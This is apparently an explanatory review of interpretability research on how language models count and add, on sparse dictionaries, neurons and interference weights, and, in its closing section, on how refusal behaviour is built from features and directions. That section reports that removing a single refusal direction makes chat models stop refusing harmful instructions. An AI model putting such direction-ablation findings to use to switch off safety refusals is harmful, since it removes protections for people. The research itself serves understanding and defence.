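Identical items are hard to count because attention takes averages, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. An attention head could get the count from the share of attention on a distinct token, such as the one before the list. If every token scores equally, that share is 1/11 for 10 items and 1/12 for 11, a difference of about 0.008. Between 100 and 101 items, the difference is only about 0.0001.

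Shrinking differences would explain why a model loses precision, but not why it suddenly gives a distant round number. Dai and Fan suggest that models have a limited number of internal states for counts and run out of them, like a person counting on their fingers. In several models, changing the symbol or the separator also moved the limit, sometimes when the number of tokens hardly changed, so these models don't seem to have a single counter that works equally well for every list.

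## Are the tables in the model or in the method used to study it?

Claude's "6 plus 9" feature and the ten ranges for character counts both came from sparse dictionaries, which rebuild or imitate a model's activity using only a few features at a time. That restriction can split a smooth quantity into ranges, so a researcher could find what looks like a table in a model that has none.

### How a smooth curve becomes a set of tiles

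Training a sparse dictionary typically reduces both the error in the rebuilt activity and the total activation of the features. Each feature adds one fixed direction, scaled by an amount that can't be negative.

Suppose a model stores some quantity as a point on a circle. Four features pointing up, down, left and right are enough to rebuild every point exactly. But a point halfway between two of them needs 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41, while a point in a feature's own direction needs a total of 1. With ten evenly spaced features, the largest total needed for any point drops to 1.05. Each feature is active on a fifth of the circle and overlaps with its neighbours. The result looks like ten detectors, although the circle itself has no divisions.

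Other tools divide the same activity into a different number of pieces. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, one for each character count. Each probe responded to a range of neighbouring counts, and their combined estimate was typically off by about 5 characters. So the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku can appear as 10 features, 150 probes or one curve. The active features and their strengths give a position on the curve, although a curve rebuilt from the features has slight kinks near each one.

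The features and the curve can both be accurate descriptions, but the list of features is longer and harder to follow, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If there were ten features for the count and ten for the line width, a full description of how the model compares them could need 100 links, one for each pair. Describing the same comparison as a rotation in the boundary heads takes one rule.

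The tax can also lead to wrong predictions. Someone who saw only the 100 links might take them for a lookup table and expect the model to fail on any pair of count and width missing from training, but someone who knew about the rotation would expect it to succeed.

It's hard to avoid the added complexity of features entirely, because the features helped the researchers find the curve. They first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. Once they had found the curve, they could draw it because a character count is a known number, but most concepts have no equally obvious scale.

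### Do different dictionaries cut in the same places?

If the tiles came only from the dictionary, a larger dictionary should produce more and narrower ones. On the circle, going from ten features to twenty still lowers the worst total slightly, from 1.05 to 1.01. But Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes had very similar ranges, which widened in the same way as the count grew. They call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the position of the first range.

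They did find some splitting. Three features were active from about 20 to 45 characters, one on lines of all widths, one mainly on long lines and one mainly near the end of the line. But these features separate different situations rather than dividing the counts more finely.

This is a good reply to the claim that the tiles are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the claim that the model itself has no divisions, because dictionaries that share an objective may also share a bias. A more direct test is to move the activity gradually along the curve and see whether the output changes smoothly or in steps. Gupta and colleagues did this with weekdays and found steps, which suggests separate entries.

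Some tiling appears in parts of the model itself, without any dictionary. Each of Claude's boundary heads responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head's output varies most when up to 10 characters remain and again when 15 to 20 remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. The heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B are also parts of the model. The method may therefore explain the exact number of tiles in some studies, but it doesn't explain tiling in general.

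### Are single neurons the right unit?

Researchers can avoid a dictionary's divisions by studying neurons directly. Many had given up on this because neurons often seem polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations, so no single neuron has a clear meaning.

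Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, Arora and colleagues pointed out that earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons. Using a better way to estimate each component's effect, they found about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that almost fully reproduced the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

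The broadest challenge came in October from Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to produce the classic evidence for superposition, but now believes that researchers misread it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original image model, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Smaller versions of the improved network had coarser categories, such as one car neuron where a larger version had neurons for particular kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things. If that holds for language models, a bigger model might have narrower detectors simply because it has room for them.

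A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and some researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the field understood less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

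*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, provides more systematic evidence. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its feed-forward layers into groups of neurons called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

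They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also let the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Finally, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

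The 73% is the most informative of these figures, because a description as loose as "arithmetic" might distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text but would help little in predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name John when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron stores one value that the model retrieves in two situations, although it seems to have two unrelated functions when judged only by its inputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing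 many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

These findings make it more likely that narrow detectors are real parts of language models, but the detectors could still carry out a general rule together. The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for sums and dates respond to particular remainders, but their outputs add up to the right position on each wave. A list of 28 accurate descriptions would leave out that addition, so describing a model neuron by neuron can also make its mechanism look more complex than it is.

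### What counts as one job?

Cammarata warns that the 90% estimate for neurons with a clear job depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it used only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was predicting the word "boat".

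The labels for arithmetic neurons have the same weakness. Under Nikankin and colleagues' 60% rule, up to two-fifths of a neuron's strongest responses can fall outside its label. Some unlabeled neurons may follow patterns that nobody looked for, including patterns that extend further than a range or a last digit. The description of the model as a "bag of heuristics" is therefore partly a result of searching for heuristics.

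### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in prediction error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

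| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also recalculated the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's result. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but had left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai counted that expert too and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

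The figure of 286,000 neurons is consistent with the 200 in Arora and colleagues' circuit. The larger figure comes from a bigger model and is the number needed to preserve its predictions on general text. The 200 neurons only have to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at its average. Even if each neuron has a clear function, though, a description of 286,000 for every token is impractical to read, unlike a description of 200.

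### Connections that training never used

Even if every neuron is easy to interpret, the connections between them may not be. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects neurons to be mostly free of superposition but thinks the residual stream is compressed, because it has to carry far more information than it has dimensions.

The compression creates accidental connections. When one component writes a direction to the stream, every later component whose input weights overlap with that direction picks up some of it. The strength of this direct link, called a virtual weight, is the product of the first component's output weights and the later component's input weights. In a stream with 256 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.06, where 1 means identical. Among 4,096 random directions, at least one will probably overlap with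 a given direction by more than 0.2.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied such links in a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out all of its about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They call a link an interference weight if it has no useful effect on the model's predictions or makes them worse.

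In one of their examples, the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct link from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The link rarely does much harm, because other parts of the model make "utions" less likely. Its effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential links from "IN". Someone who read the model's weights like a program would still find this link first and might conclude that the model had learned a strange spelling rule.

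Removing the 70% of links with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. But Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the links' total benefit would still take about 8 million links, or 2.4% of them, which is more than the model has parameters. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had described interference as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. Anthropic's graphs for sums like 36 + 59 avoid the problem by showing only the links that are active on one prompt.

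That solution works for this prompt, but interference could matter more on unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic's researchers also found many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Training is unlikely to correct such a link, because it has no effect unless both features are active. For example, a detector for results between 150 and 180 might be accidentally linked to a feature for an obscure file format, and the link could then change the answer to a subtraction in such a file. This is an inference, because Turner and colleagues measured their links on text similar to the training data. If it is right, even a complete list of a model's heuristics would not be enough to predict all its errors on unusual inputs.

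A pruned model would not help find these errors. Researchers decide which links to remove by measuring their effects on ordinary text, so they would remove the links that have an effect only on unusual inputs.

### Why an accurate explanation may not extend further

Tests of explanations have the same limitation, because a faithfulness score is an average over prompts that the researchers chose. Nikankin and colleagues used arithmetic problems that the model already answered correctly. Arora and colleagues selected neurons with 300 sentence pairs for each of four patterns, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs with the same pattern. A component that matters only when the model makes a mistake, or only in another kind of sentence, would rank low and be left out of the circuit.

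Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average, can miss a component that is active on every prompt. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly whenever the text is an arithmetic problem. If every prompt is an arithmetic problem, the neuron's average equals its actual value, so the replacement changes nothing and the circuit looks complete without it. In another kind of document, the neuron might not fire, and the model might not add at all. Many of the errors described in earlier sections were of this type, where the numbers were familiar but the model failed to select the right calculation in that context.

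Averages can also hide rare failures. A 2.9% rise in prediction error could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that 99% stayed the same while the error on the remaining 1% nearly quadrupled. Unusual inputs might well be in that 1%. Even a perfect score within the trained range can't show whether a row of detectors stops firing or saturates outside it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar objection to the Goodfire work, arguing that the choice of texts is crucial because a theory should predict behaviour in new situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on rare tokens known to cause odd behaviour, on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and on attempts to get around its safety training. Goodfire's artificial texts went beyond its corpus in one respect, since they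 activated neurons unusually strongly. But the researchers wrote them to fit the descriptions, so they could not reveal inputs that activate a neuron for reasons its description omits.

Gurnee and colleagues predicted one failure in an unfamiliar context, the miscount caused by "@@". They could do this because they had first looked at what Claude's counting heads did in a wider range of text. They would not have predicted it from the ten features and their ranges.

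## When does training produce a general algorithm?

It is hard to tell why a finished language model learned one mechanism rather than another, because retraining it a hundred times to find out would cost too much. Researchers therefore study small networks, which they can retrain many times. They train a network on one task, change a single training condition, and examine the mechanism it learns.

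### From memorised pairs to a rule

The best-known case is modular addition, where sums start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 60 + 60 gives 7. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs and kept the rest for testing.

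The network quickly got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A stored table of the training pairs can't explain the jump, because even a table that ignored the order of the two numbers would cover only about 30% of the unseen pairs.

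The finished network adds numbers by adding their positions on waves, as researchers have proposed that GPT-J does. It mainly uses five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles between 0 and 113. Because these are whole numbers, 113 has the same position as 0 on each wave, so sums wrap around at 113 without an extra step.

There is direct evidence that this network uses one rule to combine every pair of numbers, which was not the case for GPT-J. The trigonometric identity subtracts the product of the two sines from the product of the two cosines, and requires equal amounts of each product. On the first wave, Nanda and colleagues measured amounts of 44.6 and 43.6. They also fitted 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use a single wave, and replacing the neurons with these formulas raised the network's error by only 3%. Removing any one of the five waves from the output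 seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%.

Knowing the rule, they could look for it at earlier points in training:

- Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five waves.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, its answers on the training pairs came to depend on the waves, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

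So training had largely produced the rule before the jump. Someone who measured only accuracy at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network was a lookup table.

In grokking, the network succeeds on unseen combinations, the mildest of the three kinds of unfamiliar input. Each number in the test had already appeared in about 34 training pairs on each side of the plus sign. The network has no token for 113 or any larger number, so it can't be tested outside the trained range. Wrapping around at 113 is also correct in this task, but it would be aliasing in ordinary addition.

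### The Clock and the Pizza

The same task may have more than one solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two that networks learned for addition modulo 59, both of which represent numbers as points on a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one by those of the other. The Pizza takes the midpoint between them and needs only an absolute value, which ReLU units can easily compute.

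A twelve-hour clock shows how the Pizza algorithm works. The numbers 2 and 4 sit at 60 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint is in the direction of 90 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is in the same direction but nearer the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on a clock, is at 270 degrees, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line, so the network only has to identify that line to find the sum.

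The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A network can work around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

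Networks with fixed attention weights learned the Pizza algorithm, and a network with ordinary attention seemed to learn the Clock algorithm. Between these extremes, the solution changed abruptly as the strength of attention and the width of the network varied.

Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, as in the Pizza one, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc, the shape that adding the two points' coordinates produces. The paper concludes that the pure Clock doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both the Clock and the Pizza as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 3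 and by 5 identify any number below 15. A prime like 59 has no such factors, but each wave still makes most answers unlikely, and a few waves together leave only one.

This seems right for the networks in question, but it may not hold for every architecture. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator to take two letters that stand for numbers and draw the letter that stands for their sum. This model also grokked. Products of the two numbers' waves dominated the input to its neurons. The Clock algorithm uses these products, unlike the Pizza algorithm.

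How the neurons combine matters more for the dispute over heuristics. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. During training, one wave comes to dominate each neuron, and the random starting weights largely determine which one. A single neuron gives a noisy and biased signal, but the neurons that share a wave have evenly spaced phases, so their errors cancel when the network adds them up, much as in a majority vote. As with the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, describing each neuron separately would leave out the rule they apply together.

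### Small transformers that carry

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, and a carry can run through many columns. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. Most had two or three layers, and each digit was one token. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test problems, on numbers of up to 13 digits. They could not have memorised the answers, because there are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers and training used far less than 1% of them.

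The models write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out the carries in advance. They sort each column into one of three classes. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less doesn't carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more does. If the digits add up to 9, the column carries only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens each add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units. The units add up to 13, so all three columns carry and the answer is 1003.

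An earlier one-layer model worked out the carry into each column from only the two digits in the next column to the right. It got 99% of problems right but answered 901 to 555 + 446 instead of 1001. It carried correctly from the units to the tens, but it missed the carry into the hundreds because the tens digits, 5 and 4, only reach 10 when the carry from the units is added.

Quirke and colleagues searched the accurate models for the parts this method requires, and found a complete set in all 27 that could add. In one five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 parts and holding the rest at their average preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping 48 random parts preserved none. In four models, they also copied carries from one problem to another, and the affected digit changed as predicted. They could not show that any single attention head picks out the column that decides a carry.

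This is much stronger evidence for a general carrying rule than anyone has for a large language model. But each part of the model operates at a particular position in the problem, so a six-digit model has no parts for a seventh column. It has something like six linked copies of the column rule and no mechanism for repeating it. Quirke and colleagues report accuracies for the lengths each model trained on, and they don't claim that large models use this method.

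The internal signals for "carry" and "no carry" also lie closer together in models for 10 to 13 digits than in models for fewer digits. The researchers think the longer-digit models may be squeezing a place-value code into a limited space. That would make their mechanism more like the continuous estimate of the carry that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B.

### Exact worlds, local rules

A network trained on a domain with exact rules doesn't always learn them in compact form. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, now known as OthelloGPT, on move lists from random Othello games. It almost never proposed an illegal move, even in games with an opening move they had left out of training. Probes could read the board state from its activations, and editing this internal state changed the moves it proposed.

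The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. This evidence does not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

A collection of detectors for specific cases can be perfectly accurate. A move in Othello is legal if, in some direction, an unbroken row of the opponent's discs lies between the chosen square and one of your own discs. On an eight-by-eight board, there are only 960 combinations of square, direction and row length to check. A network that represented the board correctly and had a detector for each combination would identify the legal moves in every possible position. On a ten-by-ten board, it would miss every legal move that depends on the added squares.

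Other networks have gaps within the domain they were trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose a possible turn, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, including some that passed over other streets. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

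*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, describes a transformer that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. The researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, then searched for a formula that matched its output. The search didn't recover Newton's law, and it gave different formulas for different samples of solar systems. This test measures what the network carries over to a new task, so it is indirect evidence about how the network predicts orbits. Still, a network that computed orbits from gravity should have learned to predict forces easily.

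In all three domains, local regularities were enough to predict the next step in nearly all the training data, which may be why training didn't produce a general algorithm.

### Which examples the training covers

When Nanda and colleagues trained their network on enough pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose together with its accuracy on the training pairs, so it no longer grokked. Coverage also depends on which examples are included. The longest chains of carries appear in only about three in 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so Quirke and colleagues changed 60% of the training problems to include more of these and other rare cases. Similarly, the taxi model trained on random walks through the city handled detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes.

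The best evidence for ordinary text comes from Fu and colleagues. They also restricted what their 300-million-parameter transformer could see during training and repeated their probe test for a number's last digit, where a score of 0 means chance.

| Restriction during training | Probe score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens visible together | 72 |
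| At most two numbers visible together | 53 |
| One number visible at a time | 45 |
| Only two tokens visible together | 41 |

No single kind of evidence in the training text accounts for the full score. Models with high scores also learned addition faster. With further training on six- and nine-digit sums, the unrestricted model learned much faster than one whose training text had random numbers in place of the real ones. Nobody has repeated these experiments on a large pretrained model, and the evidence for such models is correlational, like Razeghi and colleagues' finding that models do better on common numbers.

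### How the tokenizer splits numbers

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, with one token for each number up to 999. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and so took up to three tokens. In the other, the two numbers and their sum each fit in a single token.

The split matters because adding long numbers in groups of three digits involves modular addition. To add 456 and 789 in the last group, the model has to write 245, which is the sum modulo 1,000, and carry 1. In the long version, training with either of two optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights) produced number vectors that a probe could sort almost perfectly by the numbers' remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

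In the short version, no sum wraps round, so nothing in the task favours a cycle. The probes stayed near chance, and the waves varied from run to run. With one of the optimizers, the model grokked from one random start but never generalised from another, on the same task and data.

What the models learned also depended on the number base. Models that added in base 15 learned remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 having no factors that would split the problem into smaller independent cycles, as 2 and 5 do for 10.

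Large pretrained models represent a number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10. But training on ordinary text can also produce these remainders, as it did in the 300-million-parameter models, so it is unknown how much the tokenizer contributes in the larger models.

### Penalties on large weights

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, so a solution that needs large weights is harder to maintain. In Nanda et al.'s network, memorising the answers took larger weights than computing them with the five waves. Once the waves could produce the answers, weight decay gradually removed the memorised ones. Grokking took much longer with weaker weight decay, and it didn't happen without weight decay or a similar restraint. He et al. also attribute the later stages of grokking to weight decay.

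Nobody has shown one mechanism replacing another in this way in a large language model. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues saw heuristics build up gradually, without replacing an earlier mechanism. Fu and colleagues also saw number representations improve smoothly during ordinary text training. Nanda and colleagues worked under very different conditions. They set the weight-decay penalty a hundred times higher than Fu and colleagues did and trained their network on the same few thousand pairs throughout.

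### Architecture and optimizer

Networks with many different architectures learn to use waves for modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports this for recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Architecture matters more when networks are trained on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues' LSTM had failed the remainder probes, but it scored 39 for last digits once they let each of its layers add its result to a running total, as a transformer's layers do.

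The effect of the optimizer depended on the architecture. Switching from the common AdamW to the newer Muon raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but lowered the score of Mamba-2, another recurrent design, from 80 to 77. The one-layer adder's trouble with long carries suggests that depth can matter too. Large pretrained models differ in data and size as well as architecture, so comparing them can't isolate any of these effects.

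### Tasks that reuse one part

A network might also learn a general procedure because it needs the same calculation in several contexts. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested this in *Assign and Add* with problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", modulo 59. The numbers to add appeared either directly or as variables. They removed about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was missing too whenever c was 1. They also kept certain variables out of the first or last place in the sum.

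The two-layer transformer got 99.4% of the missing pairs right and 99.6% of problems with variables in new places. Attention looks up the value of each variable, and a single feed-forward layer does the addition. That layer receives nearly the same input for "b + 19" as for "17 + 19", so anything it learns from plain numbers applies to variables too. On its own, this layer got 99.94% of all pairs right.

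The model learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 steps and to look up variables soon afterwards, but it needed about 15,000 steps to handle variables in all the new places. It generalised to unseen number pairs only if training included about a quarter of all pairs. For sums of two variables, it needed at least one such problem for every five with plain numbers.

Quirke and colleagues found that a model can reuse parts learned for addition to do subtraction. They copied a trained addition model into a larger network, then trained the larger network mainly on subtraction. One such model still used 42 of the 48 copied parts for addition, and 40 also for subtractions with a positive answer.

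Training one network on two tasks doesn't guarantee that it will learn a general algorithm for both. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a transformer on modular addition in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The model learned both, but its internal vectors for the same answer in the two languages were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.015 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Addition alone doesn't determine which numbers in the two languages correspond. If you double every number in one language, modulo 113, all its correct sums stay correct, and there are 12,656 relabellings of this kind. When the model also had to pick the larger of two numbers, only the true correspondence fitted both tasks, and the similarity rose to 0.843. What the model learned in one language then transferred better to the other.

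Large pretrained models reuse the same arithmetic components in different contexts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature is active in sums, tables and citations, and Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for numbers and months. But nobody has trained a large model with and without such varied contexts, so it is unknown whether the variety produced the shared components.

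## Are refusals and other safety behaviours built from many narrow detectors?

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests and admit when they don't know something. A model might learn these behaviours the way Llama3-8B learned small sums, as a set of detectors for particular cases.

If refusals worked like a lookup table, a model would have separate detectors for the kinds of harm in its training, such as poisoning, hacking and fraud, but no general judgement about harm. A request for a new kind of harm would then trigger none of the detectors, and the model would comply.

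The comparison with addition is limited because every pair of numbers has one correct sum, while people disagree about which requests are harmful. The closest equivalent to a general algorithm would be judging a request by what it could lead to, which might also catch harms that no training example described. A model could also have narrow detectors that all add to one shared signal.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one detector | Effect of removing the shared signal | Response to a kind of harm that no detector covers |
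|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, each with its own route to refusal | Refusals fail for that kind of harm | There is no shared signal to remove | Complies |
| Narrow detectors that add to a shared signal | Refusals fail for that kind of harm | All refusals fail | Complies |
| A general judgement that produces the signal | Little change | All refusals fail | Refuses |

A shared signal alone is therefore not evidence of a general judgement. In arithmetic, too, separate heuristics can all raise the score of the same answer.

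### From particular harms to a general signal

Lindsey and colleagues also examined refusals in the study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums. In one example, Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. Something in the model must therefore respond to the combination and not just to a single dangerous word, much as the "6 plus 9" feature responds to a pair of digits.

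The researchers then estimated how strongly features influence one another in general, not just on single prompts. They traced the links back from a feature for many kinds of harmful requests and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacked software. These narrow features mostly respond to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general features typically respond when a user asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate.

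By following the links forwards, the researchers found features that promote refusal. Several dozen of these were consistently influential across 200 varied harmful prompts. Their outputs fell loosely into several groups by meaning, and the researchers concluded that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

This structure is mixed, because the features for particular harms resemble entries in a lookup table but feed features that respond to harmful requests in general. Claude's response to an unfamiliar harm would depend on what else can activate the general features. If only the narrow features can, the model matches the table's second row and would comply. If broader cues such as likely injury can too, it is closer to the third row. The links found so far don't show which is the case, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight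 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

They also propose that this structure arises because the model learns about many distinct kinds of harm in pretraining, and fine-tuning then connects these to the general "harmful request" features. As evidence, they report that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. That evidence is fairly weak, because a dictionary learns features that are active in its training text, and ordinary text contains few refusals by an AI assistant. The dictionaries could therefore have missed refusal features that the model had.

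A more direct test compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, changing the activity of selected neurons affected refusals in fine-tuned models but had little effect on the behaviour of base models, which have had only pretraining. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the article shows 200 of the neurons most strongly associated with refusal, about 0.044% of the model's neurons, in layers 11 to 31. Nous Research concludes that the structure already exists in the base model and that alignment training connects it to behaviour. This fits the history that Lindsey and colleagues propose. However, a base model only continues text, so it might not produce a recognisable refusal however its neurons were changed.

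If fine-tuning mainly adds connections, a model could have learned to detect a harm during pretraining and still not refuse to help with it, because nothing links the active detector to a refusal. A researcher who found that detector would wrongly expect the model to refuse. This follows from the proposed account of how refusals form, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

### One direction or several?

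In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) report that refusals in a range of open chat models depend on a single direction in the residual stream. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless instructions too.

The experiment shows that refusals share a late step, but it leaves open what comes before that step, which could still be a set of narrow detectors. Suppose a model has one detector each for poisoning, hacking and fraud, and all three add the same vector to the residual stream. Removing the vector would stop every refusal, and adding it during a request for a cake recipe would make the model refuse, even though the model has no judgement beyond its three detectors.

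Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, where every λᵢ is zero or more.

The vectors b₁ to bₖ are at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and any vector within it strengthens refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

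Every direction in the cone affects refusal in general, so the five dimensions don't stand for five kinds of harm. The researchers found the cones by optimising them to control refusal. This shows which signals the model's later layers respond to, but the model may not produce all of those signals itself.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something closer to separate detectors. It sorted refusals into 11 categories and found a distinct direction for each. Some categories weren't about harm, such as tasks the model can't do or requests that leave out necessary information. Refusals based on safety or content policy had directions more similar to one another than to the directions for these other categories.

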